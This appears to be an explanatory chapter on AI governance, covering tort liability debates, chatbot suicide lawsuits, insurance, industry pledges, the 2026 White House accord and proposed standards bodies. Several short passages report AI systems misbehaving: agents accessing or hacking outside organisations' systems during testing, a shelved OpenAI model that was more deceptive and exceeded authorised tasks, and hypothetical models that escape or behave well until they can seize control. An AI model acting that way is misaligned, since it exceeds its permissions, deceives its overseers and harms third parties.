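Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, objected to an earlier article in which Ramakrishnan and two colleagues treated tort law mostly as a gap-filler until regulation arrived. His main complaint about negligence is that courts ask too narrow a question. If an SUV driver hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or a lighter car would have been enough. Similarly, Weil expects courts to ask whether an AI developer followed established safety practices, but not whether it should have built such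 a model at all.

Strict liability avoids the problem because the developer pays whether or not it was negligent, and so has a reason to weigh the whole risk itself. Weil thinks this matters most for bystanders. Users who dislike a dangerous chatbot can put pressure on its developer by switching to another, but victims of a cyberattack who aren't customers can't.

Ramakrishnan replies that negligence can cover the decision to release a model. In 2014, Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan also found that AI developers had defended themselves by arguing that they took reasonable precautions, and he found none that had argued its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent.

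The Pennsylvania case shows that courts can ask the broader question, but a drug that nobody should take is an extreme example. A model that millions of people use safely but that occasionally does something terrible is much harder to condemn outright. Weil is probably right that most courts would focus on the developer's testing and safeguards.

In practice the two professors' positions are closer than their labels suggest. Weil helped to design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, that would make a developer liable to third parties when its system did something that would be a tort if a human did it. This would apply only if neither the user nor any company that had modified the system intended the conduct or could have foreseen it. Ramakrishnan would make the same comparison with a human, but under his rule a developer could avoid liability with convincing evidence of reasonable care, which would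 not be a defense under Weil's.

### Charging for near misses

Strict liability alone doesn't solve the judgment-proof problem and, as the table above shows, can make it worse. Weil therefore proposes adding punitive damages, which courts usually reserve for malice or recklessness. His *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* argues that current law makes them too hard to obtain. He would make them available after smaller accidents that could have been catastrophic, which AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024) describes as "nearly catastrophic" disasters.

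Suppose, for example, that a flaw in a model has a 1% chance of causing a $50 million accident and a 0.001% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The catastrophe adds $10 million to the expected harm, but no court could collect $1 trillion. If the smaller accident happens, the court could add $1 billion in punitive damages. A 1% chance of paying $1 billion also comes to $10 million, so the developer faces the expected cost of the catastrophe in advance, through damages it may be able to pay.

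The court would have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, and experts would disagree about it by factors of a thousand. The punitive damages in this example are also 20 times the victim's actual loss, and the US Supreme Court said in 2003 that the Constitution will seldom allow punitive damages of ten or more times the loss.

Weil also acknowledges that a company might work hard to prevent the small accidents that trigger punitive damages while doing little to prevent a catastrophe. He would therefore award these damages only where the cheapest way to prevent the smaller accident would also reduce the larger risk. He accepts that the method works only for disasters that tend to be preceded by near misses. If the threats that matter most are unlikely to produce them, he concedes, the prospect of liability probably won't deter companies enough. An AI system that behaved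 well until it could seize control would be one such threat.

### Ball's case for protecting developers

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, worries that courts will hold developers liable for what other people do with their models. He expects AI to become a foundation for the whole economy, like railways, telephone networks, electricity and the internet. American law removed or severely limited those providers' tort liability for misuse by their customers. If every industry relies on AI for much of what it does, he argues, no company could bear the risk of all that activity.

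He gives the example of a start-up that turns a frontier developer's model into a sales agent. A struggling company buys the agent and tells it to be more aggressive. In a few of its many thousands of conversations, the agent makes false and damaging claims about competitors. The struggling company and the start-up both seem more responsible than the developer, but the developer has the most money, so the plaintiff's lawyers will want to sue it.

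At trial, the plaintiff's lawyers would ask whether the developer could predict its model's outputs or fully explain how the model works, and the developer would have to say no. The lawyers would then present the developer's published safety framework as evidence that it knew about the dangers. Ball shares Ramakrishnan's concern, since a company that had written less about its risks would be easier to defend. He also objects that a judge's ruling in such a case could change how the whole industry works without a vote by any elected official.

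Ball would not protect developers from liability for their own misconduct. He thinks xAI, for example, should be liable if a model it was testing internally escaped and began to scam people. He also says liability protection on its own would probably be unwise, and would offer it to companies that opt into certification by private bodies under government oversight. A later Hyperdimensional essay grants that supporters of liability have a point about rewarding companies for safety and security.

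The comparison with electricity is weaker for models that a developer runs on its own servers than for models with published weights. A power company cannot tell whether a customer is running a hospital or a fraud, and it cannot refuse to power only the fraud. A developer that runs its own model can often detect misuse and block it, because it can monitor conversations, refuse certain requests and close accounts. It has little control over published weights, although it did choose to publish them.

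Ramakrishnan also wants to limit liability for misuse. If a model teaches a novice to code well, and the novice later uses that skill to steal from a digital wallet, Ramakrishnan doesn't think the developer should pay. But he calls a complete exemption indefensible. If a model gives information about suicide to a user in obvious distress, and the developer failed to install readily available monitoring that would have detected the distress, he thinks the family should be able to sue.

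### Garcia and Raine

The first major lawsuits over harm from general-purpose chatbots concern suicides. Sewell Setzer III, who was 14, died in February 2024 after forming an intense emotional bond with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service where people talk to customised characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google in federal court in Florida in October 2024. She claimed negligence, product liability and deceptive trade practices, and blamed the chatbot's humanlike design and lack of safeguards, according to AI Frontiers.

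In May 2025 the judge refused to dismiss the main claims and held that the chatbot was a product under product liability law. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle the case, along with four related ones in Florida, Texas, Colorado and New York. The families avoided a long trial with an uncertain result, but no jury decided whether the companies had been careless. The trial judge's early ruling does not bind other courts.

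The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager, sued OpenAI in a California state court on 26 August 2025, claiming that ChatGPT had encouraged him to kill himself. They also alleged that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had brought forward the launch of GPT-4o to beat a Google release by one day. According to the complaint, this squeezed months of safety evaluation into a week, and Altman overruled safety staff who wanted more time. On 6 November plaintiffs filed seven more suits against OpenAI, several with similar allegations.

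OpenAI replied on 25 November that GPT-4o had passed thorough testing, including for effects on mental health, and that Adam had a pre-existing mental illness. The testing is a defence to negligence, but Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule would make it harder for OpenAI to rely on. His rule would not settle the question of causation raised by OpenAI's claim about Adam's illness.

A family suing for negligence must show that the chatbot contributed to the death and that more careful testing would have prevented it. Ramakrishnan expects judges to relax the second requirement when a company has clearly been careless, as they have in some cases about drugs and missing warnings. Under strict liability, the family would need to prove only that the chatbot caused the death, but that could still be very hard.

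The lawsuits have already made allegations about OpenAI's internal decisions public, though courts have not yet tested them. Ramakrishnan counts such disclosure as an advantage of negligence liability, because plaintiffs who must prove carelessness have a reason to investigate what the company did.

### Whether victims can collect

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, nine months after the settlements. Investors had once valued it at more than $1 billion. It had more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*.

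Character.AI blamed its bankruptcy on high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", in a court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). Lawsuits were therefore one cause among several, and the company might have failed without them.

Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to Character.ai's intellectual property, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. The court approved rules for an auction on 4 November, according to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). In early December the company announced that a bidder had won its platform for more than $32 million, subject to the court's approval.

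If that sale were the only source of money, it would cover about 64 cents of each dollar of debt, before counting bankruptcy costs and any new injury claims. A US bankruptcy filing also pauses most lawsuits against the company. People with injury claims are usually paid after lenders whose loans are secured on the company's assets, and they share what is left with suppliers and other ordinary creditors.

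The families who settled in January are in a better position if they have already received their money. Other families may still be able to claim on the company's insurance, or sue Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology and hired its founders. But a victim of a small developer with no wealthy partner could win in court and still receive very little.

The bankruptcy also weakens the next company's incentive to be careful. Ramakrishnan warns that a developer facing a ruinous judgment may "gamble for resurrection", taking greater risks in the hope of earning enough to survive. Character.AI chose an orderly sale, but a frontier developer in the same trouble might race to release a more powerful model.

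### Europe's new product law

The EU is making product liability claims easier. Its revised Product Liability Directive counts software as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it will apply to products that companies put on the market after that date. Victims don't have to prove carelessness, but they must still show that the product was defective and that the defect caused their injury.

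The directive helps with both. A court can order the maker to hand over evidence. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if the victim shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. That could matter a great deal for a neural network that even its developer doesn't fully understand. If the maker is outside the EU, the victim can often sue an importer or representative inside it.

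The directive also has limits. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage and loss of personal data files, but not purely financial loss or discrimination. Only individuals can claim. Makers may also be able to escape liability by showing that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available when they sold the product. AI developers might well use this defence.

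The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. These provisions would have applied only to AI, so the proposal was an AI-specific rule in support of general law. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

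The argument resumed in the autumn of 2026, when several members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei and Axel Voss, criticised gaps in the law or weak enforcement after AI agents got into outside organisations' systems during testing. Henna Virkkunen, who leads the Commission's work on technology, maintained that the existing AI Act was enough (Jahangir 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*). A company that an agent hacked during a developer's internal test could not claim under the new product liability directive, because the company is not an individual and nobody had put the agent on the market.

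### How insurance prices risk

Insurance could solve part of the judgment-proof problem. If the law required the firm with $100 million in assets to carry $1 billion in cover, and the earlier probabilities were annual, the premium would be $10 million a year without the safeguards and $5 million with them, ignoring the insurer's costs and profit. The firm would save $5 million by spending $2 million on the safeguards, so it would have the same incentive to adopt them as a firm that could pay for the whole harm. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* discusses compulsory insurance for training and deploying advanced AI for this kind of reason.

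The discount works only if the insurer can tell whether a firm has the safeguards and how much they help. Otherwise it must charge careful and careless firms the same, and a firm with cover may take less care because someone else will pay. Insurers try to prevent this by inspecting customers, making them pay the first part of each loss, capping the total payout and excluding some risks. They can also make safeguards a condition of cover, which gives them some of the power of a regulator.

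Insurance is much harder to price when many customers can suffer a loss at once. When losses are unrelated, the insurer can predict their total fairly well. If 10,000 businesses each have a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year, the insurer should expect about 100 claims totaling $100 million, and in almost every year the total will be between $70 million and $130 million. It can therefore charge each business $10,000, plus something for its costs and profit.

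Now suppose all 10,000 businesses use the same AI model, and each year there is a 1% chance that one fault in it hits all of them. The average cost is still $100 million a year, but an insurer would on average face no claims in 99 years out of 100 and a $10 billion bill in the other. It would need to have $10 billion available to back policies that bring in little more than $100 million a year in premiums. This is a realistic worry because so many products now rely on a few frontier models.

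### AI cover in 2026

Many older insurance policies neither mention nor exclude AI, so businesses may have cover that their insurers never meant to sell. Insurers have begun to remove this cover. Late in 2025, AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley asked US regulators for permission to offer AI exclusions, according to the Financial Times, although AIG said it had no plans to use them at that point. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard wording for much of the US industry, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies.

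Specialist insurers now offer some of that cover. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025, the start-up Armilla began offering policies through Lloyd's of London that pay out when a customer's AI tool performs much worse than it did when Armilla assessed it. The assessment gives the insurer a baseline, which is easier to establish for a customer-service chatbot with one job than for a frontier model with many uses.

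Frontier developers have struggled to buy enough insurance. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had obtained cover of up to $300 million for AI risks, though one person familiar with the policy said the true figure was much lower. OpenAI and Anthropic were also considering setting aside investors' money to pay claims. For comparison, Anthropic agreed that year to pay $1.5 billion to settle a single copyright case.

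Rare catastrophes are the hardest to insure. Insurers estimate risk from past claims, and there are none for an AI-assisted pandemic. AI models also change within months, so even a good record of claims would soon be out of date. The loss could exceed the insurer's assets, in which case the policy would compensate victims for little of what they lost.

Governments have dealt with this before by sharing the risk. Under a US law of 1957, nuclear operators must carry private insurance, now about $500 million for each large site. If an accident costs more than that, all of them contribute to a common pool. The law caps the industry's liability at the combined total, roughly $16 billion. A similar scheme for frontier AI would make some money available to victims. But it would need a statute written for AI, and the cap would bring back the problem in the negligence calculation, because developers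 would have no financial reason to prevent harm beyond it.

### Speed and scope

Garcia's case settled about 15 months after it was filed and almost two years after her son's death. By the time a court rules on a model's safety, the developer may have already withdrawn the model.

But companies can respond to lawsuits before courts rule. OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025, about a month after the Raine family sued. Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its chatbots that November, before it had settled or lost a case. Both companies were also under pressure from regulators and the press, so the lawsuits were only part of the reason. Still, the companies chose the remedies themselves, and no legislature had to pass a new rule first.

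Liability works best when someone has suffered a serious physical injury, can trace it to a particular system and can find a defendant with money. Negligence then applies to almost any use of AI, including internal testing that product rules would miss. Liability works much less well when the loss is purely financial, when millions of people each lose a little, or when an attacker used a model that leaves no logs. If the harm exceeds the developer's assets and insurance combined, victims can recover only a share of what remains.

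## Self-regulation by AI companies

Liability leaves each company to judge which precautions are worth paying for. Under self-regulation, the industry writes its own rules about those precautions and applies them to itself. People also use the term for arrangements in which a government plays some part. These arrangements vary widely in who checks the companies and what a company loses by breaking the rules.

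### From pledges to licensed regulators

A pledge is a public promise, which companies often make together and at a government's request. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Amazon, made eight promises to the Biden White House, including promises to test their models and protect their weights. Nine more companies had joined by July 2024. The White House announced the pledges alongside plans for an executive order and bipartisan legislation, according to the summary in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

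A company writes its own safety framework. The framework usually names a dangerous capability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and lists the safeguards the company must have in place before it releases a model with that capability. The company also runs the tests, interprets the results, and can rewrite the framework.

An industry standards body sets common rules for several companies. It may inspect the companies itself or approve outside auditors to do so. Its power depends on what it can withhold, such as membership or a certificate that customers want.

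A government-licensed private regulator writes rules and inspects companies, but a public authority supervises it and the companies cannot simply leave. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, is close to this model. Brokers fund it, and federal law requires most of those who deal with the public to join. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, must approve most of its rules and can overturn its penalties.

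| | Who writes the rules | Who checks | What a company risks by breaking them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge | Companies, often with a government | Often nobody | Bad publicity |
| Company safety framework | The company | The company, sometimes with outside testers | Bad publicity, or a fine where a law such as SB 53 applies |
| Industry standards body | The industry | The body or its approved auditors | Loss of membership or certification |
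| Licensed private regulator | The regulator, under government supervision | The regulator | Fines, or loss of the right to do business |

General law can give a pledge some force. If a company breaks a public promise, the Federal Trade Commission may be able to sue it for deceiving consumers. But if the promise is vague, it is hard to prove that the company broke it.

### Why a company might skip the tests

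Suppose two firms are about to release competing models, and each must decide whether to spend two months testing for dangers. If both test, the public trusts the industry and each firm gets a payoff of 3. If only one tests, the other reaches the market first and gets 4, while the firm that tested loses customers and gets 1. If both skip the tests, neither gains a lead, accidents damage trust in both, and each gets 2. The table gives firm A's payoff first.

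| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A skips | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Firm A does better by skipping testing whether or not B tests. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B tests, and 2 instead of 1 if B skips. B faces the same payoffs, so both firms skip and get 2 each, although both would prefer that they both test and get 3 each. Economists call this a free-rider problem, because a firm that skips alone benefits from public trust earned by the other firm's testing. A promise to test doesn't change either firm's incentives if there is no penalty for breaking it.

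Now suppose that any firm that skips is certain to face a penalty of 2.

| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| A skips | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each firm is now better off testing, whatever the other does, because 3 is more than 2 and 1 is more than 0, so neither has to trust the other.

The penalty must be likely as well as large. Skipping gains a firm 1 in either case, so the expected penalty has to be more than 1. A penalty of 2 is enough if inspectors catch more than half of the firms that skip, but it has to be more than 4 if they catch only one in four. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, but the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is probably far less than a month's lead over a competitor is worth.

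Firms that compete repeatedly can sometimes keep testing without a penalty for skipping it. Suppose each firm tests as long as the other does, but permanently stops once the other skips. A firm that skips gets 4 instead of 3 in that round, but 2 instead of 3 in every later round. Skipping is worthwhile only if the firm values each round less than half as much as the one before. But this arrangement works only if each firm can see whether the other tested. It also fails if a firm believes that winning the current round will decide the whole race, as some people in AI do.

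OpenAI openly allowed for this problem when it revised its safety framework in April 2025. Under the revised framework, OpenAI may relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to check first that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

The payoffs are invented, and a firm that skips testing may do worse than the table shows, because customers may leave, employees may resign, and victims may sue. If being the only firm to skip testing were worth only 2.5, a firm that expected its competitor to test would test too. How far self-regulation can work therefore depends partly on how much a company's carelessness harms the company itself.

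### Scoring the 2023 promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked what the 16 companies had done about their pledges. They used the wording of the eight pledges to divide them into 30 yes-or-no indicators. The pledge on societal risks, for example, became four questions about whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children.

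For each company and indicator, the researchers searched for documents the company had published by the end of 2024. They gave one point if the documents showed that the company had kept that part of its promise, and zero otherwise. They did not use leaks, press reports or outside analyses.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83%, equivalent to 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple came last with 13%. Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off, and earlier signatories tended to do better. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Membership may help, but the members are also among the companies with the most staff and the most experience of publishing safety documents.

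The companies did worst on protecting model weights. They averaged 17% (8 of 48 possible points), and 11 companies scored zero. Some of the 11, such as Palantir and Scale AI, do not mainly develop models, so this promise suited them poorly.

The 53% figure is not the share of promises that the companies kept, because a company got no point for work it had done without publishing anything about it. Only one of the eight promises was about public reporting, and companies have good reasons not to describe in public how they guard their weights or look for spies among their staff. The scores could also be too generous, because they rely on companies' own accounts of what they did, and a blog post about a safety team doesn't show that the team can stop a launch.

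The scores also can't show whether the pledges changed what companies did. OpenAI had outsiders attack GPT-4 to find its flaws before it made any pledge to the White House. Measuring the effect of the pledges would require knowing what each company would have done without them. Partly to answer this question, Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report publicly on each pledge, for example six months after making it. They also found that nobody had set up a way to monitor the 2023 pledges, and their scores are better evidence for that criticism than for any estimate of compliance.

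Later scorings cover more recent behaviour but have similar limits. In the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 *AI Safety Index*, Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest overall grade of the eight companies, a C+. No company got better than a D for its plans to prevent a loss of control over highly capable AI. The institute campaigns for stricter rules on AI, but it had outside experts do the grading. The Stanford-led *Foundation Model Transparency Index* reported that the average company's score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. The fall is partly due to tougher questions and a different list of companies. Both indexes mostly measure what companies choose to reveal.

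### The chemical industry's promise

Self-regulation in older industries has a longer record, and researchers can measure its physical outcomes. In December 1984 a gas leak from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The chemical industry feared that the public would stop tolerating its plants. Canadian producers created the Responsible Care programme in 1985, and the main US trade association adopted it in 1988. Members promised to follow codes on matters such as preventing pollution, handling chemicals safely and talking to people living near their plants.

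The US association required its members to join the programme, but for many years it did not require outside inspection, and members had little reason to fear expulsion. Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme worked anyway. They used the toxic-release reports that federal law required from factories to compare members' plants with other chemical plants from 1987 to 1996, allowing for differences in size and type of business.

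The study found that more polluting companies were more likely to join the programme. It found no evidence that joining made companies improve faster, and some evidence that members improved more slowly than non-members. The programme apparently gave poor performers a respectable label without requiring them to improve, and good performers had no way to stand out from them.

In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger studied a longer period, from 1988 to 2001, and concluded that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted air pollution by about 16% relative to comparable plants outside the programme. But in a companion study, they found that membership appeared to cut the likelihood of an accident by more than two-thirds.

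The firms' incentives could explain why these results differ. An explosion destroys a company's own equipment and injures its own workers, so the company has reason to follow advice on preventing explosions even if nobody checks. Pollution mostly harms the neighbours, so the company has less reason to reduce it unless someone checks. Other explanations are possible, and both studies depend on statistical adjustments for the kinds of company that joined. Still, Responsible Care seems to have helped companies do things that were already in their interest.

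Sanctions may also affect which companies join. Lenox and Jennifer Nash (2003) compared four industry programmes in *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection* and found that only the forest-products programme, which had expelled companies for breaking its rules, attracted cleaner-than-average members. Because the study covered only four programmes, something else about forestry could explain the difference, but the finding fits what King and Lenox saw in the chemical industry. The US chemical association began requiring outside certification only in the mid-2000s, about 20 years after Bhopal.

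### The nuclear industry's inspectors

American nuclear utilities moved faster. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, they created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) by the end of that year. INPO inspects every US nuclear plant about every two years, using teams that include experienced staff from other utilities who can recognize a badly run control room.

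Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes how the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) gained its power. The title refers to the utilities' belief that another serious accident at any plant could close every plant. INPO grades each plant, and its president began to reveal the grades at a private annual meeting of the utilities' chief executives. An executive whose plant did badly had to face his peers, who knew that his failure could ruin them too. The industry's own insurer also took the grades into account when setting premiums.

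Peer pressure was not always enough. INPO warned the Philadelphia Electric Company for years about poor management at its Peach Bottom plant, with little effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the company's directors bluntly that its management had failed, and the company's top executives soon left. INPO's criticism had much more effect once the government had closed the plant.

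Safety improved greatly in these years. In 1980 a typical US reactor shut itself down unexpectedly about seven times a year, and by the late 1990s it did so less than once a year. INPO probably contributed, but nobody can say how much because the federal regulator tightened its own rules over the same period.

Neither INPO nor the regulator prevented a near disaster at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 2002 workers found that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The regulator had pressed for the inspection that revealed the damage, but only after letting the owner postpone it. Backing self-regulation with a regulator helps, although the regulator can also be too accommodating.

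Frontier AI developers resemble the nuclear utilities in that a disaster at one would probably bring restrictions on all. But INPO worked under much more favourable conditions. Most utilities in the 1980s had regional monopolies, so they could share their methods without losing customers to one another. AI developers compete for the same customers and staff, and each may see the others' methods as a way to get ahead. INPO's inspectors could also judge a reactor against decades of engineering knowledge, whereas there is no settled way to establish that a frontier model is safe.

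### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed a new pledge. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Trump published it as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using his preferred term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (Duball; Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). All except xAI had signed the 2023 pledges.

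The text is short, at two pages including the signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies should set up:

- Internal controls should monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and ensure that models do not hack other systems or gain access to them in unintended ways.
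- An internal team should check that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator should assess the controls as well.
- An independent committee of the board should receive reports from all of these people and make sure that the company acts on them.

The wording about hacking came after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all reported that models had reached outside systems during testing. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models accessed other organisations' systems without permission.

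The outside auditor is an improvement on the 2023 pledges. Companies' financial accounts are checked in similar layers, but the law requires those audits, a public body supervises the auditors of listed companies, and executives who sign false accounts can go to prison. Under the accord, the auditor's findings go to a committee of the company's own board, and reports on the agreement mention no duty to publish them. Duball reports that no one announced any enforcement mechanism. Trump called the accord "morally binding". In the game above, the accord may help a company's own directors see that it has skipped a test, but it doesn't add a penalty for skipping one.

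Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters that the accord was only "a start", and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg described it the same way. But David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, already treated it as a success, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute welcomed the accord as a path towards a self-regulatory standard but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

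The companies agreed to keep meeting to develop standards, and the text leaves open the possibility that governments may eventually turn the measures into law. Trump also said he was considering a 10-person board to police AI safety but did not name any members, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). If such a board could inspect and punish companies, the accord would be much closer to the arrangement that worked for nuclear power.

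In early December, companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia made further pledges by signing the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for responsible development that grew out of a meeting with King Charles III in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a British non-profit, drafted them, according to LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. Two weeks earlier, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which lists the gaps in Britain's own arrangements. The principles fill none of these gaps, which include the lack of statutory powers to get access to models, of independent verification of companies' safety claims, and of a power to stop dangerous activity.

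### The planned Standards Authority

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led body modelled on FINRA that would test the most powerful AI systems before their public release. He expected industry to provide most of the funding, because the body would need highly paid experts and a lot of computing power. The Trump administration was considering an independent regulator of this kind, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). That month the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* warned that such a body's success would depend on design choices that people were already making.

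A draft executive order that would have provided for federal oversight failed to win enough support inside the administration. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic then began planning a body without federal oversight, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to reporting by The Information summarised in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026).

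The authority's standards would cover how developers test models before release, how they report incidents and who is qualified to audit them, according to Stan. The Chinese financial news site 金融界, in *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), adds that the authority would turn the companies' earlier pledges into specific standards of practice. That would address the complaint that the 2023 pledges were too vague to check. The planners had not decided whether the authority would test models itself, as a centre in the US Commerce Department does now.

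Without federal oversight, the comparison with FINRA is misleading. A broker that FINRA expels generally cannot keep serving the public, because federal law requires membership, but an AI developer that left the Standards Authority could keep selling its models. The companies have not explained what the authority could do to a member that broke its rules, and the developers most likely to cut corners may never join.

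Some companies already object to the proposed standards body. Zuckerberg reportedly advised Trump against it (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the largest American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*). Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to his biggest competitors writing them. The companies have also asked for an exemption from antitrust law, which is unlikely to ease his concerns.

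The authority could still become powerful if others used its standards. An insurer could refuse to cover a developer without a certificate, as the nuclear industry's insurer rewarded good grades from INPO. Government departments could choose to buy only certified models, and courts could consult the standards in negligence cases. Each of these would penalize developers that break the rules, and none would require a new AI statute.

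The threat may also come from legislators. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that in November 2026 California officials proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors in AI labs, and Representative Lori Trahan released a new version of her FRONTIER Act, which would set a federal minimum for AI legislation. Trump opposes new federal legislation, so for now the threat comes mostly from the states. A company that expects a strict law if self-regulation fails has more reason to make self-regulation work, but it may also be tempted to do just enough to delay the law.

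### OpenAI's shelved model

In a recent case of self-regulation, OpenAI shelved the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in late September 2026, having planned it for October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within the tasks that users had authorised, according to Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

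OpenAI therefore gave up a flagship release for safety reasons, at real commercial cost, and no court or regulator is known to have ordered it to. This is hard to reconcile with the view that companies' standards are only for show. OpenAI wrote in November, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, so it lost several weeks rather than a product line.

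But OpenAI was also under unusual pressure. Its agents had hacked another company in July. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in mid-September, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society. The day after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the hacking began, so the company had apparently ignored some warnings and acted on others within the same year.

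A plausible explanation is that the July incident changed what OpenAI stood to lose. Releasing a deceptive model after a public scandal could have brought lawsuits, new laws and lost customers, so skipping the precaution no longer looked like a gain of 1. If so, the decision is evidence that companies regulate themselves under scrutiny, but much weaker evidence of what they do without it. Outsiders cannot tell how many other models came close to the limit, because they learn about a shelved model only if the company or someone inside it discloses it.

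### Regulatory markets

*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes a way to keep the industry's expertise while adding the compulsion that pledges lack. A government would decide what results it wants, and private companies would compete to achieve them.

The government might first set a limit on how often AI agents may cause serious security breaches. It would then license private regulators that showed they had a credible way to keep developers within the limit. Every developer above a certain size would have to hire one of them. The regulators would write detailed rules, inspect developers and compete for their business by finding cheaper or less intrusive methods. The government would check the regulators' results and withdraw the licence of any that allowed too much harm.

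This approach is attractive because officials would not have to understand every new model. They would need to define acceptable outcomes and measure them, while specialist firms kept up with the technology. A private regulator that invented a better test could profit from it immediately, whereas a government agency might need years to change its rules. Dean Ball proposes a similar but voluntary system, which would protect developers from some lawsuits if they accept private certification.

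The danger is that developers would choose the most lenient regulator. Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks that created mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later collapsed. The threat of losing a licence is meant to prevent this. Suppose a regulator earns $20 million a year and expects to keep its licence for ten years. If overlooking a client's failings would bring in an extra $5 million but carry a 10% chance of losing the licence, the expected loss would be about $20 million, far more than the gain. The threat works only if the government has a reasonable chance of noticing that the regulator overlooked those failings.

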